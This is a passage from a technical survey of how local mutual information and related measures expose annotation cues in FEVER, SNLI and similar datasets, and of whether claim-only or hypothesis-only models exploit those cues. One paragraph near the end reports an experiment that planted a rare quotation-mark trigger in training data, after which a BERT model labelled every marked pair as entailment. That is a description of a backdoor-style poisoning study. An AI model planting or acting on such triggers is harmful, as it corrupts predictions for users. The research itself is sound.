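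A researcher can also keep LMI and report p(l|w) beside it, as Schuster and colleagues do for FEVER. Readers can then see whether a phrase ranks high because it is a strong cue or because it is common.

### What the scores add up to

LMI has a mathematical property that LF-LMI lacks: its values can be added up to give meaningful totals. For a single phrase, summing over the labels gives

Σ_l LMI(w,l) = p(w) · Σ_l p(l|w) · log( p(l|w) / p(l) )

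because p(w,l) equals p(w) × p(l|w). The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p(l|w) from p(l), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only if the phrase leaves the probability of every label unchanged. The total for a phrase is therefore its frequency times the amount by which it shifts the labels as a whole.

This total gives a very different picture of "is a". The values below are again in millionths, and the totals come from unrounded scores.

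| Bigram | LMI with REFUTES | LMI with SUPPORTS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 2,362 | −527 | 1,836 |
| is a | 839 | −790 | 49 |
| rare name pair | 48 | 0 | 48 |

The bigram "is a" appears more often than expected in REFUTES claims and less often than expected, by the same amount, in SUPPORTS claims, and its two scores nearly cancel out. Added together, they show that the bigram provides about as much information about the label as a pair of names that occurs three times. Its score of 839 for REFUTES comes almost entirely from scoring one label at a time.

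Summing over all phrases as well as all labels gives

Σ_w Σ_l p(w,l) · log( p(w,l) / (p(w) · p(l)) )

which is the definition of the mutual information between phrase and label. It measures how much, on average, one randomly chosen phrase occurrence reduces uncertainty about the label of its claim. Each LMI score is one term of this sum, hence "local".

The entropy of the labels, which is the uncertainty to be reduced, is 0.500 in natural-log units for a 20% to 80% split, or about 500,000 millionths. "Did not" contributes 1,836 millionths, less than 0.4% of the total, because only one in 500 bigram occurrences is "did not". Even the sum over all bigrams would understate how much a whole claim reveals about its label, since a claim in this dataset has ten bigrams and a classifier can use them together. LMI also does not measure how much accuracy a cue can add, which depends on whether the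 cue changes the best guess. "Is a" does not change it, because SUPPORTS is still much more likely than the other label.

### The log-likelihood ratio

A close relative of LMI, the log-likelihood ratio G², uses all four cells of the table of observed and expected counts:

G² = 2 · Σ O · ln(O/E)

G² compares how well the observed counts fit two assumptions, that the phrase and the label are independent and that they are not. Multiplying the LMI of a phrase and a label by 2N gives the contribution of one of the four cells to G². For "did not", the REFUTES cell contributes 472 and the SUPPORTS cell −105. The two cells for all other bigrams together add 1, so G² is 368.

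For "is a", the REFUTES cell contributes 168, but G² is only 10.2 because the other cells cancel most of it. The name pair has a G² of 9.7. "Did not" therefore has by far the highest G², and the other two phrases are close together. The LMI totals over both labels showed the same pattern because, for any phrase that makes up a small part of the data, G² is approximately 2N times the phrase's total LMI.

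Evert also gives a simpler version that needs only one cell:

simple-ll = 2 · ( O · ln(O/E) − (O − E) )

It subtracts the surplus from local-MI, which removes the part of the score that a phrase gets just for being common. The result is 220 for "did not", 7.7 for "is a" and 4.9 for the name pair. In his "bucket" example, this measure ranks "spade" third and leaves "the" out of the top ten, although "a" still ranks second.

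Neither version shows the direction of the association. A phrase that is rarer than expected in REFUTES claims can have as high a G² as one that is more common than expected, so the researcher has to check whether O is larger or smaller than E. In a dataset with only two labels, a phrase also has the same G² for both. LMI has a sign and gives each label its own list, which makes the lists easier to read as descriptions of what annotators wrote.

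### Splitting the claims into phrases

Researchers who apply the same formula to the same claims can get different lists if they split the text differently. The top bigrams that Schuster and colleagues report for FEVER include "incapable being", "starred movie" and "from united". These words are not neighbours in normal English, so the program must have dropped words such as "of", "a" and "the" before forming pairs. It kept "to" and "not", since "failed to" and "did not" also appear. "Is a" would therefore not be a bigram, which removes one source of common, nearly neutral phrases before scoring.

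Extracting bigrams also requires a rule for punctuation. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* lists "s name" as a bigram, evidently because the program split possessives at the apostrophe. *Using Fisher's Exact Test to Evaluate Association Measures for N-grams* (2021), a study of word sequences in general English, excludes sequences that cross a punctuation mark, so the last word before a comma and the first word after it do not form a bigram.

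The length of the n-grams matters because LMI depends on frequency. Schuster and colleagues chose bigrams because they found them easier to understand than other lengths, but bigrams divide the occurrences of a single word among several entries. In SNLI, "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times and "nobody has" 340 times, always in contradictions. Each bigram scores in proportion to its count, and the word "nobody" would score at least as much as the two together. A cue that combines with many different words can therefore be split among so many bigrams that none ranks high.

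A claim containing "did not have" adds to the counts of both "did not" and "not have", so both phrases can appear in the list even though they reflect the same habit. The LMI scores of overlapping phrases are therefore not separate pieces of evidence about the claim.

### Counting occurrences or claims

Each claim is labeled only once, but counting every occurrence of a phrase gives double weight to a claim that contains "is a" twice. The alternative is to count the claims that contain the phrase at least once and let N be the number of claims.

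Counting claims instead of phrase occurrences changes only the scale of the scores in the invented dataset. No bigram occurs twice in a claim, so each bigram's count stays the same while N falls from 100,000 to 10,000, and every LMI score becomes ten times as large. If phrases repeat within claims, the ranking can change too. Counting claims also directly gives coverage, the share of claims that contain a cue. But each claim then counts once for every different phrase in it, so the scores no longer add up to the mutual information between a randomly chosen phrase and its label.

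Mixing the two ways of counting is riskier than choosing either. Suppose the REFUTES claims in the invented dataset had 11 bigrams each and the SUPPORTS claims 9.75. The total would still be 100,000 bigrams, but 22% of them would be in REFUTES claims. "Is a" also has 22% of its occurrences in REFUTES claims, so its LMI would be zero. A researcher who took the base rate from the claims would still use 20% and get 839 millionths. "Is a" would then seem to be a cue for REFUTES only because REFUTES claims are longer and contain more bigrams. "Did not" would be much less affected, scoring 2,362 millionths with the 20% base rate and 2,204 with the 22% rate.

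Lengths differ by label in datasets such as SNLI. The error from a mismatched base rate would be largest for the most frequent phrases, which LMI already tends to rank too high.

### Rare phrases, zeros and negative scores

Association measures are unreliable for very rare n-grams, so *Using Fisher’s Exact Test to Evaluate Association Measures for N-grams* includes only sequences that occur at least three times. A minimum count makes a great difference to PMI rankings. When Evert required at least five occurrences near "bucket", the one-off words disappeared and "slop", "spade" and "mop" moved into the top five.

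A minimum count matters less at the top of an LMI list because the formula already gives rare phrases low scores. In the invented dataset, a bigram found only in REFUTES claims would need 53 occurrences to outrank "is a". But a researcher who takes the top 1,000 phrases may still include many that occur only a few times, and in small datasets even the top phrases may be rare.

If a phrase occurs in the data but never with a certain label, its PMI with that label is the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. Baroni and Evert deal with the same problem in G² by treating 0 · log 0 as 0, which is sound because O · log(O/E) approaches zero as O does. If the phrase does not occur at all, p(l|w) is also undefined, since it is zero divided by zero. Three names near the top of FEVER's training list for NOT ENOUGH INFO are missing from its development set. Schuster and colleagues mark the names' development-set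 LMI as impossible to compute but print 0.00 for p(l|w), so a reader could wrongly conclude that the names occurred there with other labels.

By the convention for zeros, a phrase that never occurs with a label gets an LMI score of zero, the same as a phrase that occurs with the label exactly as often as expected. For a given expected count E, O · ln(O/E) is lowest when the observed count O is about 37% of E (exactly E divided by e, the base of natural logarithms). "Did not" has an expected count of 160 in SUPPORTS claims. Its observed count of 34 gives −527 millionths. A count of 59 would give −589, and a count of 10 would give only −277, although 10 would be much stronger evidence that the phrase is underrepresented in those claims.

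The bottom of an LMI list therefore doesn't reliably show which phrases are under-represented for a label. Those phrases are easier to find at the top of the other labels' lists, because a phrase that is missing from SUPPORTS claims must be over-represented under another label.

### Logarithms and base rates

The base of the logarithm changes the scores but not the ranking of phrases. Evert uses base 2, which makes every score 1.44 times its natural-log value, so 2,362 millionths for "did not" would become 3,408. Schuster and colleagues do not specify a base. Román Jaimes reports an LMI of 1,961.5 for "nobody is", which fits a natural logarithm multiplied by the raw count, without division by N. That figure cannot be compared with the 1,478 millionths reported for "did not" in FEVER, although both are called LMI.

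Unequal base rates are harder to correct for. The highest possible PMI for a label is log(1/p(l)), reached when a phrase occurs with no other label. In the invented dataset, this maximum is 1.609 for REFUTES but only 0.223 for SUPPORTS. A bigram that occurs 200 times, always in REFUTES claims, would have an LMI of 3,219 millionths. If all 200 occurrences were in SUPPORTS claims, its LMI would be 446 millionths, although it would predict the label just as reliably. In FEVER's training set, where SUPPORTS is the most common label and REFUTES the least common, the maximum PMI for REFUTES is about 2.7 times that for SUPPORTS. Lower scores on the SUPPORTS list therefore partly reflect the base rates and do not by themselves show that its cues are weaker.

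The same problem affects comparisons between two parts of one dataset. For "did not" and REFUTES, Schuster and colleagues report that p(l|w) rises from 0.83 in FEVER's training set to 0.90 in its development set, while LMI falls from 1,478 to 1,038 millionths. The difference in base rate explains nearly all of the fall. REFUTES claims make up about 20% of the training set but a third of the development set, so the phrase raises the label's probability by a smaller factor in the development set. With these shares as p(l), PMI falls by 29%, close to the 30% fall in LMI.

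## What the scores show in FEVER

Schuster and colleagues ranked the bigrams in FEVER's training claims by LMI, then looked up the same bigrams in the development set, a smaller set researchers use to test a system before the official evaluation. A phrase that predicts a label in the training claims helps a system only if it also predicts that label in claims the system has not seen.

### Phrases in refuted claims

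The table lists the ten bigrams with the highest LMI for REFUTES in the training set. LMI is in millionths, and "share" is the conditional label probability, the fraction of a bigram's occurrences that fall in REFUTES claims.

| Bigram | Share, training | Share, development | LMI, training | LMI, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1,478 | 1,038 |
| yet to | 0.90 | 0.96 | 721 | 743 |
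| does not | 0.78 | 0.68 | 680 | 243 |
| refused to | 0.87 | 0.97 | 638 | 679 |
| failed to | 0.88 | 0.96 | 613 | 220 |
| only ever | 0.86 | 0.82 | 526 | 350 |
| incapable being | 0.89 | 0.96 | 511 | 732 |
| to be | 0.50 | 0.65 | 438 | 454 |
| unable to | 0.88 | 0.95 | 369 | 346 |
| not have | 0.78 | 0.92 | 352 | 211 |

Only three of the ten contain "not", which the annotation interface highlighted to discourage its use. Six others negate or restrict a claim without it. *Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) quotes the refuted claim "Toy Story is incapable of being a film." Few people would write that sentence unprompted, but an annotator who has to negate "Toy Story is a film" without using "not" could easily arrive at it. The interface may have made "not" rarer, but it seems to have encouraged other cues that are at least as reliable.

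"To be" ranks above "unable to", although only half of its occurrences are in REFUTES claims, compared with 88% for "unable to". It ranks higher because it is more frequent, occurring about 3.4 times as often by a calculation from the scores. It probably doesn't reflect a separate annotator habit. Phrases such as "has yet to be" and "failed to be" contain it, so part of its association with REFUTES may come from bigrams higher up the list.

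### Phrases for the other two labels

The top ten for SUPPORTS have much lower scores:

| Bigram | Share, training | Share, development | LMI, training | LMI, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| united states | 0.64 | 0.44 | 271 | 268 |
| least one | 0.90 | 0.77 | 269 | 267 |
| at least | 0.72 | 0.48 | 256 | 163 |
| person who | 0.90 | 0.61 | 162 | 135 |
| stars actor | 0.86 | 0.71 | 143 | 111 |
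| won award | 0.80 | 0.56 | 133 | 50 |
| american actor | 0.79 | 0.45 | 126 | 55 |
| starred movie | 0.88 | 0.80 | 100 | 34 |
| from united | 0.82 | 0.67 | 100 | 108 |
| from america | 0.89 | 0.74 | 96 | 108 |

Several of these come from vague claims, which annotators wrote when they had to make a true claim more general. Eisenschlos and colleagues quote two supported claims of this kind, "Woody Allen is a person" and "The Shining was directed". Phrases such as "person who", "starred movie" (from "starred in a movie") and "at least one" fit the same pattern.

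The low LMI scores of cues for SUPPORTS make them look weaker than they are. In the training set, 90% of the occurrences of "least one" are in SUPPORTS claims, and 90% of those of "yet to" are in REFUTES claims. Judging by the scores, "least one" is also slightly more frequent. Yet its LMI is 269, against 721 for "yet to", entirely because SUPPORTS has a higher base rate.

For NOT ENOUGH INFO, the phrases are less reliable:

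| Bigram | Share, training | Share, development | LMI, training | LMI, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| worked with | 0.40 | 0.56 | 221 | 129 |
| s name | 0.59 | 0.65 | 99 | 106 |
| award winning | 0.52 | 0.79 | 98 | 208 |
| wyatt earp | 0.42 | absent | 96 | absent |
| finished college | 0.68 | 0.42 | 86 | 10 |
| and it | 0.42 | 0.73 | 86 | 254 |
| will ferrell | 0.46 | absent | 79 | absent |
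| can be | 0.35 | 0.48 | 75 | 72 |
| and he | 0.38 | 0.59 | 74 | 52 |
| tim rice | 0.41 | absent | 70 | absent |

"Worked with" and "finished college" suggest claims about details of a person's life that a Wikipedia introduction often omits. The three names, by contrast, are unlikely to appear often in the development claims, because Thorne and colleagues put all the claims written from any one Wikipedia page into the same set. A model that learned to associate Wyatt Earp with NOT ENOUGH INFO would therefore gain little on the development set. Distinguishing such topical bigrams from "worked with" requires the development set as well as the training scores.

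### Comparing the training and development sets

Unequal base rates make the two LMI columns hard to compare. In the training set, 55.0% of claims are labeled SUPPORTS, 20.5% REFUTES and 24.5% NOT ENOUGH INFO, while in the development set each label accounts for a third. A higher base rate lowers a phrase's PMI, but it should also raise the joint probability p(w,l), because the label has more claims in which its phrases can occur.

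The LMI of "did not" falls by about the same proportion as its PMI, so its joint probability with REFUTES must have stayed almost the same. If annotators had used the phrase equally often in the REFUTES claims of both sets, that probability would have risen by about 63% and the LMI would have gone up. The phrase must therefore be about 40% less common in the REFUTES claims of the development set.

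The conditional label probability is easier to interpret, though it also depends on the base rates. Of every 100 training occurrences of "least one", 90 are in SUPPORTS claims. Balancing the labels would reduce those 90 to about 55 and increase the other 10 to between 14 and 16, depending on how they divide between REFUTES and NOT ENOUGH INFO. The SUPPORTS share would therefore fall to 77–80% even if annotators wrote in exactly the same way. In the development set, it is 77%.

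The same calculation for "did not" predicts a share between 0.85 and 0.93. The actual share is 0.90, so the rise from 0.83 does not indicate a stronger cue. Eight of the ten REFUTES bigrams have a higher share in the development set. The other two, "does not" and "only ever", fall to 0.68 and 0.82, which are still above the base rate of one third.

Schuster and colleagues found that the two sets matched less closely for the other labels than for REFUTES. For SUPPORTS, the balancing accounts for much of the apparent weakening. Seven of the ten bigrams have a development share within about a point of the predicted range or above it. The other three, "person who", "won award" and "american actor", fall further below it.

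To measure whether the cues persist, they also correlated the bigrams' shares in the training and development sets. The correlation was between 0.5 and 0.8 for the top 50 to 100 bigrams for REFUTES and SUPPORTS, and it dropped at around rank 400. The results for NOT ENOUGH INFO were less stable. Annotators wrote both sets under the same instructions, so these figures show that the cues occur throughout FEVER, but not whether they occur in claims from elsewhere. A system tested only on FEVER's development set can still benefit from the cues, which is why Schuster and colleagues also wrote a test set in which no phrase predicts the label.

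### How many claims contain a cue

A list of ten phrases covers few claims, so Schuster and colleagues also counted the development claims that contain any of the top 1,000 bigrams for a label. They write that 57.6% of REFUTES claims contain one of that label's bigrams and that 59.5% of these are labeled REFUTES. The second figure can't be right as worded, because all REFUTES claims are labeled REFUTES. They chart the counts against the 6,666 claims of each label, which suggests that about 3,840 development claims with any label contain one of the REFUTES bigrams, and that about 2,285 of those are REFUTES claims.

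On that reading, 34.3% of REFUTES claims contain a bigram from their own label's list, the same figure Schuster and colleagues found. The share is 32.8% for SUPPORTS and 16.2% for NOT ENOUGH INFO. But four in ten of the claims with a REFUTES bigram have a different label, so a list of 1,000 bigrams must include many weak cues.

The three figures average about 28%. A classifier that labeled that share of the claims correctly and guessed at random on the rest would reach about 52% accuracy. BERT reached 61.7% from the claims alone, so it must also have used something not in these lists, such as single words, longer patterns or knowledge about the subjects.

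### Claim-only classifiers and world knowledge

Schuster and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a claim's wording from that of a model's prior knowledge. Their main experiment for this used InferSent, the neural network that Poliak and colleagues had trained on hypotheses alone. They preferred it to BERT because BERT's pretraining data included Wikipedia.

A network like InferSent represents each word by a list of numbers, called an embedding. GloVe embeddings come from counts of which words occur near each other in a large body of text, so related words such as "Paris" and "France" have related numbers before the network is trained on any claims. Schuster and colleagues trained one version of InferSent with GloVe embeddings and another with random ones. The table gives the percentage accuracy of both versions on the development set and, for comparison, that of two systems that use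 evidence.

| Classifier | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | none | 33.3 |
| Decomposable Attention Model | claim and evidence | 52.1 |
| InferSent, random embeddings | claim | 54.1 |
| InferSent, GloVe embeddings | claim | 57.3 |
| BERT | claim | 61.7 |
| NSMN, the leading system in FEVER's shared task | claim and evidence | 69.7 |

With random embeddings, InferSent scored only 3.2 points lower and kept 87% of its advantage over the baseline. It still beat the Decomposable Attention Model, the best of the original FEVER baselines, even though that model had access to evidence. Schuster and colleagues conjectured that world knowledge is not the main reason claim-only classifiers succeed.

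The control shows that a network can reach 54.1% by learning only from FEVER's training claims and their labels. Because the data is split by Wikipedia page, the network is unlikely to have done this mainly by memorizing facts about particular people or films. It could still have learned some general facts about the world from the claims, such as that many actors are American.

The 3.2 points don't measure only knowledge either. GloVe assigns similar vectors to words used in similar ways, such as "unable" and "incapable", so it can help a network recognize an unusual negation after learning the common ones. This would improve the network's use of cues without any knowledge of the claim's subject.

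The experiment also doesn't explain why BERT scored 4.4 points higher than InferSent with GloVe. The gain could come from facts in Wikipedia or from making better use of the claims' wording. Thorne and Vlachos got a very similar result with RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, which scored 61.5% on the claims alone. Without the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, it scored 79.1%, and Eisenschlos and colleagues report the same figure for BERT. Guessing between two equally common labels gives 50%, so 79.1% is 58% of the way from chance to a perfect score. With all three labels, RoBERTa got only 42% of the way, which fits the weaker cues for NOT ENOUGH INFO.

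A 2019 experiment with GloVe is weak evidence about the role of knowledge in current language models. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, asked models to label a claim and cite the sentences they relied on. They then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, over several rounds. A model that relies on evidence should soon switch to NOT ENOUGH INFO, but existing models often kept their first answer. One model labeled as supported the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the relevant sentence was deleted, it gave the same verdict and cited an unrelated sentence.

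Deng and colleagues attribute this mainly to stored knowledge. Some of the persistence may be legitimate, because a second sentence that supports the claim can remain after the first deletion. The claim's wording also stays the same in every round, so the test cannot fully separate knowledge from cues, but a model not trained specifically on FEVER's labels has had less opportunity to learn those cues. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* also attributes claim-only accuracy to stored knowledge. In its experiments, giving models the correct evidence improved their accuracy by at most 20 points on FEVEROUS, the dataset where it helped most. Knowledge may therefore matter far more today than it did for InferSent.

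### Other rankings of the same dataset

Later researchers applied the same formula to FEVER and got different lists. Eisenschlos and colleagues compared FEVER with a dataset they collected through a game, and Park, Min and colleagues (2021), in *FaVIQ*, compared it with claims they generated from search questions. The table gives the top six REFUTES bigrams from each analysis.

| Analysis | Top REFUTES bigrams |
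|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, training set | did not, yet to, does not, refused to, failed to, only ever |
| Eisenschlos and colleagues, training set | did not, not a, was not, incapable of, is only, is incapable |
| Eisenschlos and colleagues, development set | is only, only a, incapable of, is incapable, was only, did not |
| Park and colleagues | is only, only a, incapable of, is not, was only, is incapable |

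The order for Eisenschlos and colleagues' training set follows the scores in their appendix. Their main text lists "is only" first, although its score (622) is lower than that of "did not" (859).

The lists differ largely because the two later analyses kept very common words such as "a" and "of". Keeping them splits "is only a" into the bigrams "is only" and "only a", which recur in many claims. Schuster and colleagues' program dropped such words, so "only" was spread over many rare bigrams and appears in their top ten just once, in "only ever".

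Their list therefore understates an important cue. *Maintaining Quality in FEVER Annotation* (Schulte, Binau and Derczynski, 2020) counted single words in samples with equal numbers of each label. "Only" and "not" each appeared in about 4% of claims, and 90% of the claims with "only" had the same label, compared with 86% for "not". An annotator can easily write a refutable claim with "only". For example, a page that describes someone as an actor and director refutes the claim that the person is only an actor.

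Because Park and colleagues keep common words, their top six bigrams for SUPPORTS are "is a", "a film", "of the", "is an", "in the" and "in a", and "at least one" and the other vague phrases do not appear. The scores also depend on the set-up. Eisenschlos and colleagues' value for "did not" is nearly six times that of Schuster and colleagues, which could be due to dividing by the number of claims instead of the number of bigrams. In both sets of scores, "did not" scores about twice as high as "yet to".

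### The cues in Czech

FEVER's cues also persist in translation. Ullrich, Drchal and colleagues (2022) created CsFEVER by translating the claims into Czech with DeepL, a machine-translation service, and matching the English evidence pages to their Czech counterparts. They kept 127,328 claims, 69% of the original set, and copied the labels from the English data. The cues could carry over wherever DeepL translated the negation correctly, even though no Czech annotators wrote the claims.

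In samples with equal numbers of each label, 91% of the claims that contained "není" ("is not") were labeled REFUTES. The paper's text instead gives 0.57 for "není" and 0.55 for "pouze" ("only"). These are probably the shares minus the third expected by chance, a correction that Schulte and colleagues also use. If so, the share for "pouze" is about 88%, close to that of "only" in English.

Ullrich and colleagues concluded that these words have a limited effect on the dataset because their coverage is low. "Není" appears in only about 2% of claims. But Czech usually negates a verb with the prefix "ne-", so a count of single words treats each negated verb as a separate cue. "Nebyl" ("was not") appears in about 1% of claims and "nehrál" ("did not play") in fewer than 0.5%, and the REFUTES share is again 91% for both. In English, these would all count as "not". Grouping Czech words by the prefix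 would give a better estimate of how common negation is, if it excluded words such as "nejlepší" ("best"), which begin with the same letters but are not negative.

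## When a high score means the evidence is not needed

A high LMI score shows that a phrase and a label occur together more often than expected in the data used to compute the score. A system can do without the evidence only if the association also holds in the test claims and is strong enough to change the label it would guess without evidence. Even then, a model that has the evidence may not be relying on the phrase.

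### What a single cue is worth

In the invented dataset of 10,000 claims, 80% are labeled SUPPORTS, so always guessing SUPPORTS gives 80% accuracy. If a guesser switches to REFUTES whenever a claim contains a certain bigram, it gets the REFUTES claims with that bigram right but the SUPPORTS claims with that bigram wrong.

| Bigram | LMI with REFUTES (millionths) | Claims gained | Claims lost | Change in accuracy (points) |
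|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 2,362 | 166 | 34 | +1.32 |
| is a | 839 | 880 | 3,120 | −22.40 |
| rare name pair | 48 | 3 | 0 | +0.03 |

The change in accuracy is the coverage of the cue times the difference between two conditional probabilities:

change = coverage · ( p(l|w) − p(m|w) )

Here l is the label the cue points to and m is the label the guesser would otherwise choose. "Did not" has a coverage of 2%, so the change is 0.02 × (0.83 − 0.17), or 0.0132.

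"Is a" has the second-highest LMI but adds nothing, because SUPPORTS remains the better guess and a sensible guesser would ignore the phrase.

The name pair's 0.03-point gain probably wouldn't hold on new claims. If the pair has no real connection with the label, three new occurrences would include 0.6 REFUTES claims on average, and switching the prediction to REFUTES would lose more correct answers than it gained.

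A cue's value also depends on how common each label is. "Is a" occurs in 44% of the invented REFUTES claims and 39% of the SUPPORTS claims. If the dataset had 5,000 claims of each label and the annotators wrote in the same way, guessing REFUTES for claims with "is a" and SUPPORTS for the rest would give 52.5% accuracy, 2.5 points above chance. "Did not" would add 3.9 points. A phrase that is useless in an unbalanced training set can therefore be useful on a balanced test set such as FEVER's.

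### How weak cues add up

A classifier can combine cues that would not change its guess individually. Suppose two phrases each raise the probability of REFUTES from 20% to 40%. With either phrase alone, SUPPORTS is still the better guess. In terms of odds, each phrase takes REFUTES from 1:4 to 2:3, which multiplies the odds by 8/3. If the phrases occur independently of each other within each label, a claim that contains both has odds of

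1/4 × 8/3 × 8/3 = 16/9

The probability of REFUTES is then 64%, so it becomes the best guess. A cue as weak as "is a" multiplies the odds by only 1.13, so it would take twelve such cues to overturn a lead of four to one.

Phrases in real claims often overlap, as "did not" and "not have" do in "did not have", so multiplying their effects would count the same writing habit twice. A logistic classifier can avoid this because it learns one weight per feature and fits all the weights together.

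Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on the answers in TruthfulQA, without the questions. The benchmark pairs each of 790 questions with one correct and one incorrect answer. The classifier used six features of each answer: the number of negation words, whether the answer began with one, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, the average word length and the variety of vocabulary. It was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

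Leaving out the negation count lowered accuracy to 62.5%, while leaving out any other feature lowered it by less than one point. The opening negation seemed to add nothing only because the count already covered it. Namjoo and colleagues also measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.641 without the count, and to 0.592 without either negation feature. Removing cues one at a time can therefore hide the contribution of a cue that overlaps with another.

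*Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in NLI data and models, points out that claim-only accuracy measures the combined effect of all such patterns without showing what they are. LMI identifies individual phrases but can't measure their combined effect.

A list of phrases can leave much of a claim-only model's advantage over a constant guess unexplained. In balanced samples of FEVER, "only" and "not" each appear in about 4% of claims, and 90% and 86% of those claims have the same label. By the formula above, the two words together can add at most about 7 points to the accuracy of a constant guess. BERT's claim-only score is 28 points above that baseline, so at least three-quarters of its advantage must come from something other than these two words.

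### Whether a model with evidence uses the cues

In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021), Du, Manjunatha and colleagues used LMI to look for reliance on cues in models given both the claim and the evidence, or both the hypothesis and the premise. They ranked the single words in FEVER and MultiNLI by LMI for each label and took the top 5%, which were mainly function words, negations, numbers and punctuation. They then estimated how much each word in a training example contributed to BERT's prediction.

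They measured each word's influence on the prediction with integrated gradients. The method starts with an input in which every word is represented by zeros, moves to the real input in small steps, and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each word along the way. The table gives the percentage of examples in which the most influential words included a word from the top 5% by LMI.

| Words considered | MultiNLI | FEVER |
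|---|---|---|
| most influential word | 25.3 | 10.8 |
| two most influential | 51.3 | 26.9 |
| three most influential | 66.0 | 31.4 |

Du and colleagues conclude that the models overuse the words with the highest LMI. Their percentages are hard to interpret, though, because the paper gives no comparable figure for a word picked at random. These words are also among the most common, so they make up far more than 5% of any text. On FEVER, picking words at random might even produce a figure higher than 10.8%.

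They also found that the most influential word was in the claim in 99.4% of SUPPORTS examples, 99.9% of REFUTES examples and 83.8% of NOT ENOUGH INFO examples. However, they applied integrated gradients only to the final layers of the model, and by that point BERT has already mixed information from the evidence into its representation of each word in the claim. A model that had properly compared "Lakers" in the claim with "Giants" in the evidence could produce the same pattern, so these percentages don't show that the model ignores the evidence.

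Their behavioural tests are more convincing. The FEVER model's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 54.0% on Schuster and colleagues' test set, in which no phrase predicts the label. In another experiment, they planted a cue by putting an unusual quotation mark in front of 10% of the entailed hypotheses in MultiNLI's training data, about 3% of all pairs. A smaller version of BERT trained on this data reached 82.0% accuracy on ordinary test pairs, almost the same as without the cue. When they added the mark to every hypothesis in a test set, the model labelled every pair as entailment, even though it was also given the premises.

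This shows that a cue with low coverage can completely override the evidence if it is almost perfectly reliable. Natural cues are less reliable. In FEVER's training data, 17% of the occurrences of "did not" are in claims with a label other than REFUTES, so a model that always predicted REFUTES for claims containing the phrase would keep making errors during training, which it could reduce by using the evidence.

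Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested natural cues by changing the premise and keeping the hypothesis. They chose SNLI examples that simple models had labelled correctly, mostly from the hypothesis alone, and edited each premise by hand so that a different label became correct. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted the original premise, which put the girl in a lush green field, but followed from the edited one, which put her in the Sahara.

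RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI pairs, correctly labelled 76% to 90% of the edited examples for five of the six label changes. It scored only 42% on the sixth, from neutral to entailment. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI often contain an added detail or reason, and the model may have kept treating such details as unsupported even when the new premise stated them. A simpler model that used both the premise and the hypothesis but ignored most word order scored 16% overall.

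Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning sign that a model may ignore the premise, but doesn't prove that it does. Their results support this, but the title's claim that "they don't" ignore it is too strong. Averaged over the edited SNLI examples, 50 for each type of change, RoBERTa's accuracy was about 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. Cues in the hypothesis probably account for some of the difference.

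Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, ran this kind of test without editing by hand. They replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset, which almost always makes "neutral" the correct label. They then counted how often models changed an initial prediction of entailment or contradiction.

On RTE, an older NLI dataset, fine-tuned models changed their answers at least 97% of the time when the premise became irrelevant. On MultiNLI, the figure ranged from 47% to 82%, so even the best model kept nearly a fifth of its answers. This contrast could have been predicted from hypothesis-only accuracy, which was much further above the baseline on MultiNLI than on RTE. But partial-input accuracy would have been misleading for three reading-comprehension datasets, where models given part of the input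 beat the baseline by 32 to 71 points, yet models given the full input changed their answers more than 95% of the time.

Whether a model uses the cues thus depends on the dataset and the model, and a claim-only score isn't enough to tell. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. Its test moves one cue in the record of the agent's actions but leaves the error in place, so any change in the judgement must come from moving the cue.

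### Shortcuts that a claim-only test misses

A claim-only score near the baseline can also mislead. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed a version of SNLI that anyone with both sentences could solve without understanding either. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the combination determined the label:

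| Code word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so it does not indicate the label on its own. If the combinations are equally common, its LMI is zero for every label. Neither a hypothesis-only nor a premise-only classifier gains anything from the code words, but a model given both inputs can score 100% by learning nine combinations.

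Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI. BERT labelled 70.1% of the test set correctly from the hypotheses alone. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had got wrong without the noun. For example, the classifier predicted entailment from the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" alone, but contradiction when the noun "camera" was added. In the training data, children near cameras are often smiling, and workers contradicted those captions by writing that the children were crying.

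The noun "camera" provides some information about the scene, so it is less arbitrary than a code word. But nobody could verify the hypothesis from it, and a list of suspicious phrases in the hypotheses would not include it.

In claim verification, the most obvious shortcut that uses both the claim and the evidence is word overlap. A system can answer SUPPORTS when the evidence contains most of the claim's words, without understanding either text. Rao and Callison-Burch examined how much reasoning beyond word overlap current benchmarks require. They used LLMAggreFact, a collection of nine datasets for checking whether a document supports a claim, and had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning and a verdict for 30,400 examples. They kept the 24,100 examples whose verdict matched the dataset's label, and sorted the reasoning into six types after reading a sample of 1,000.

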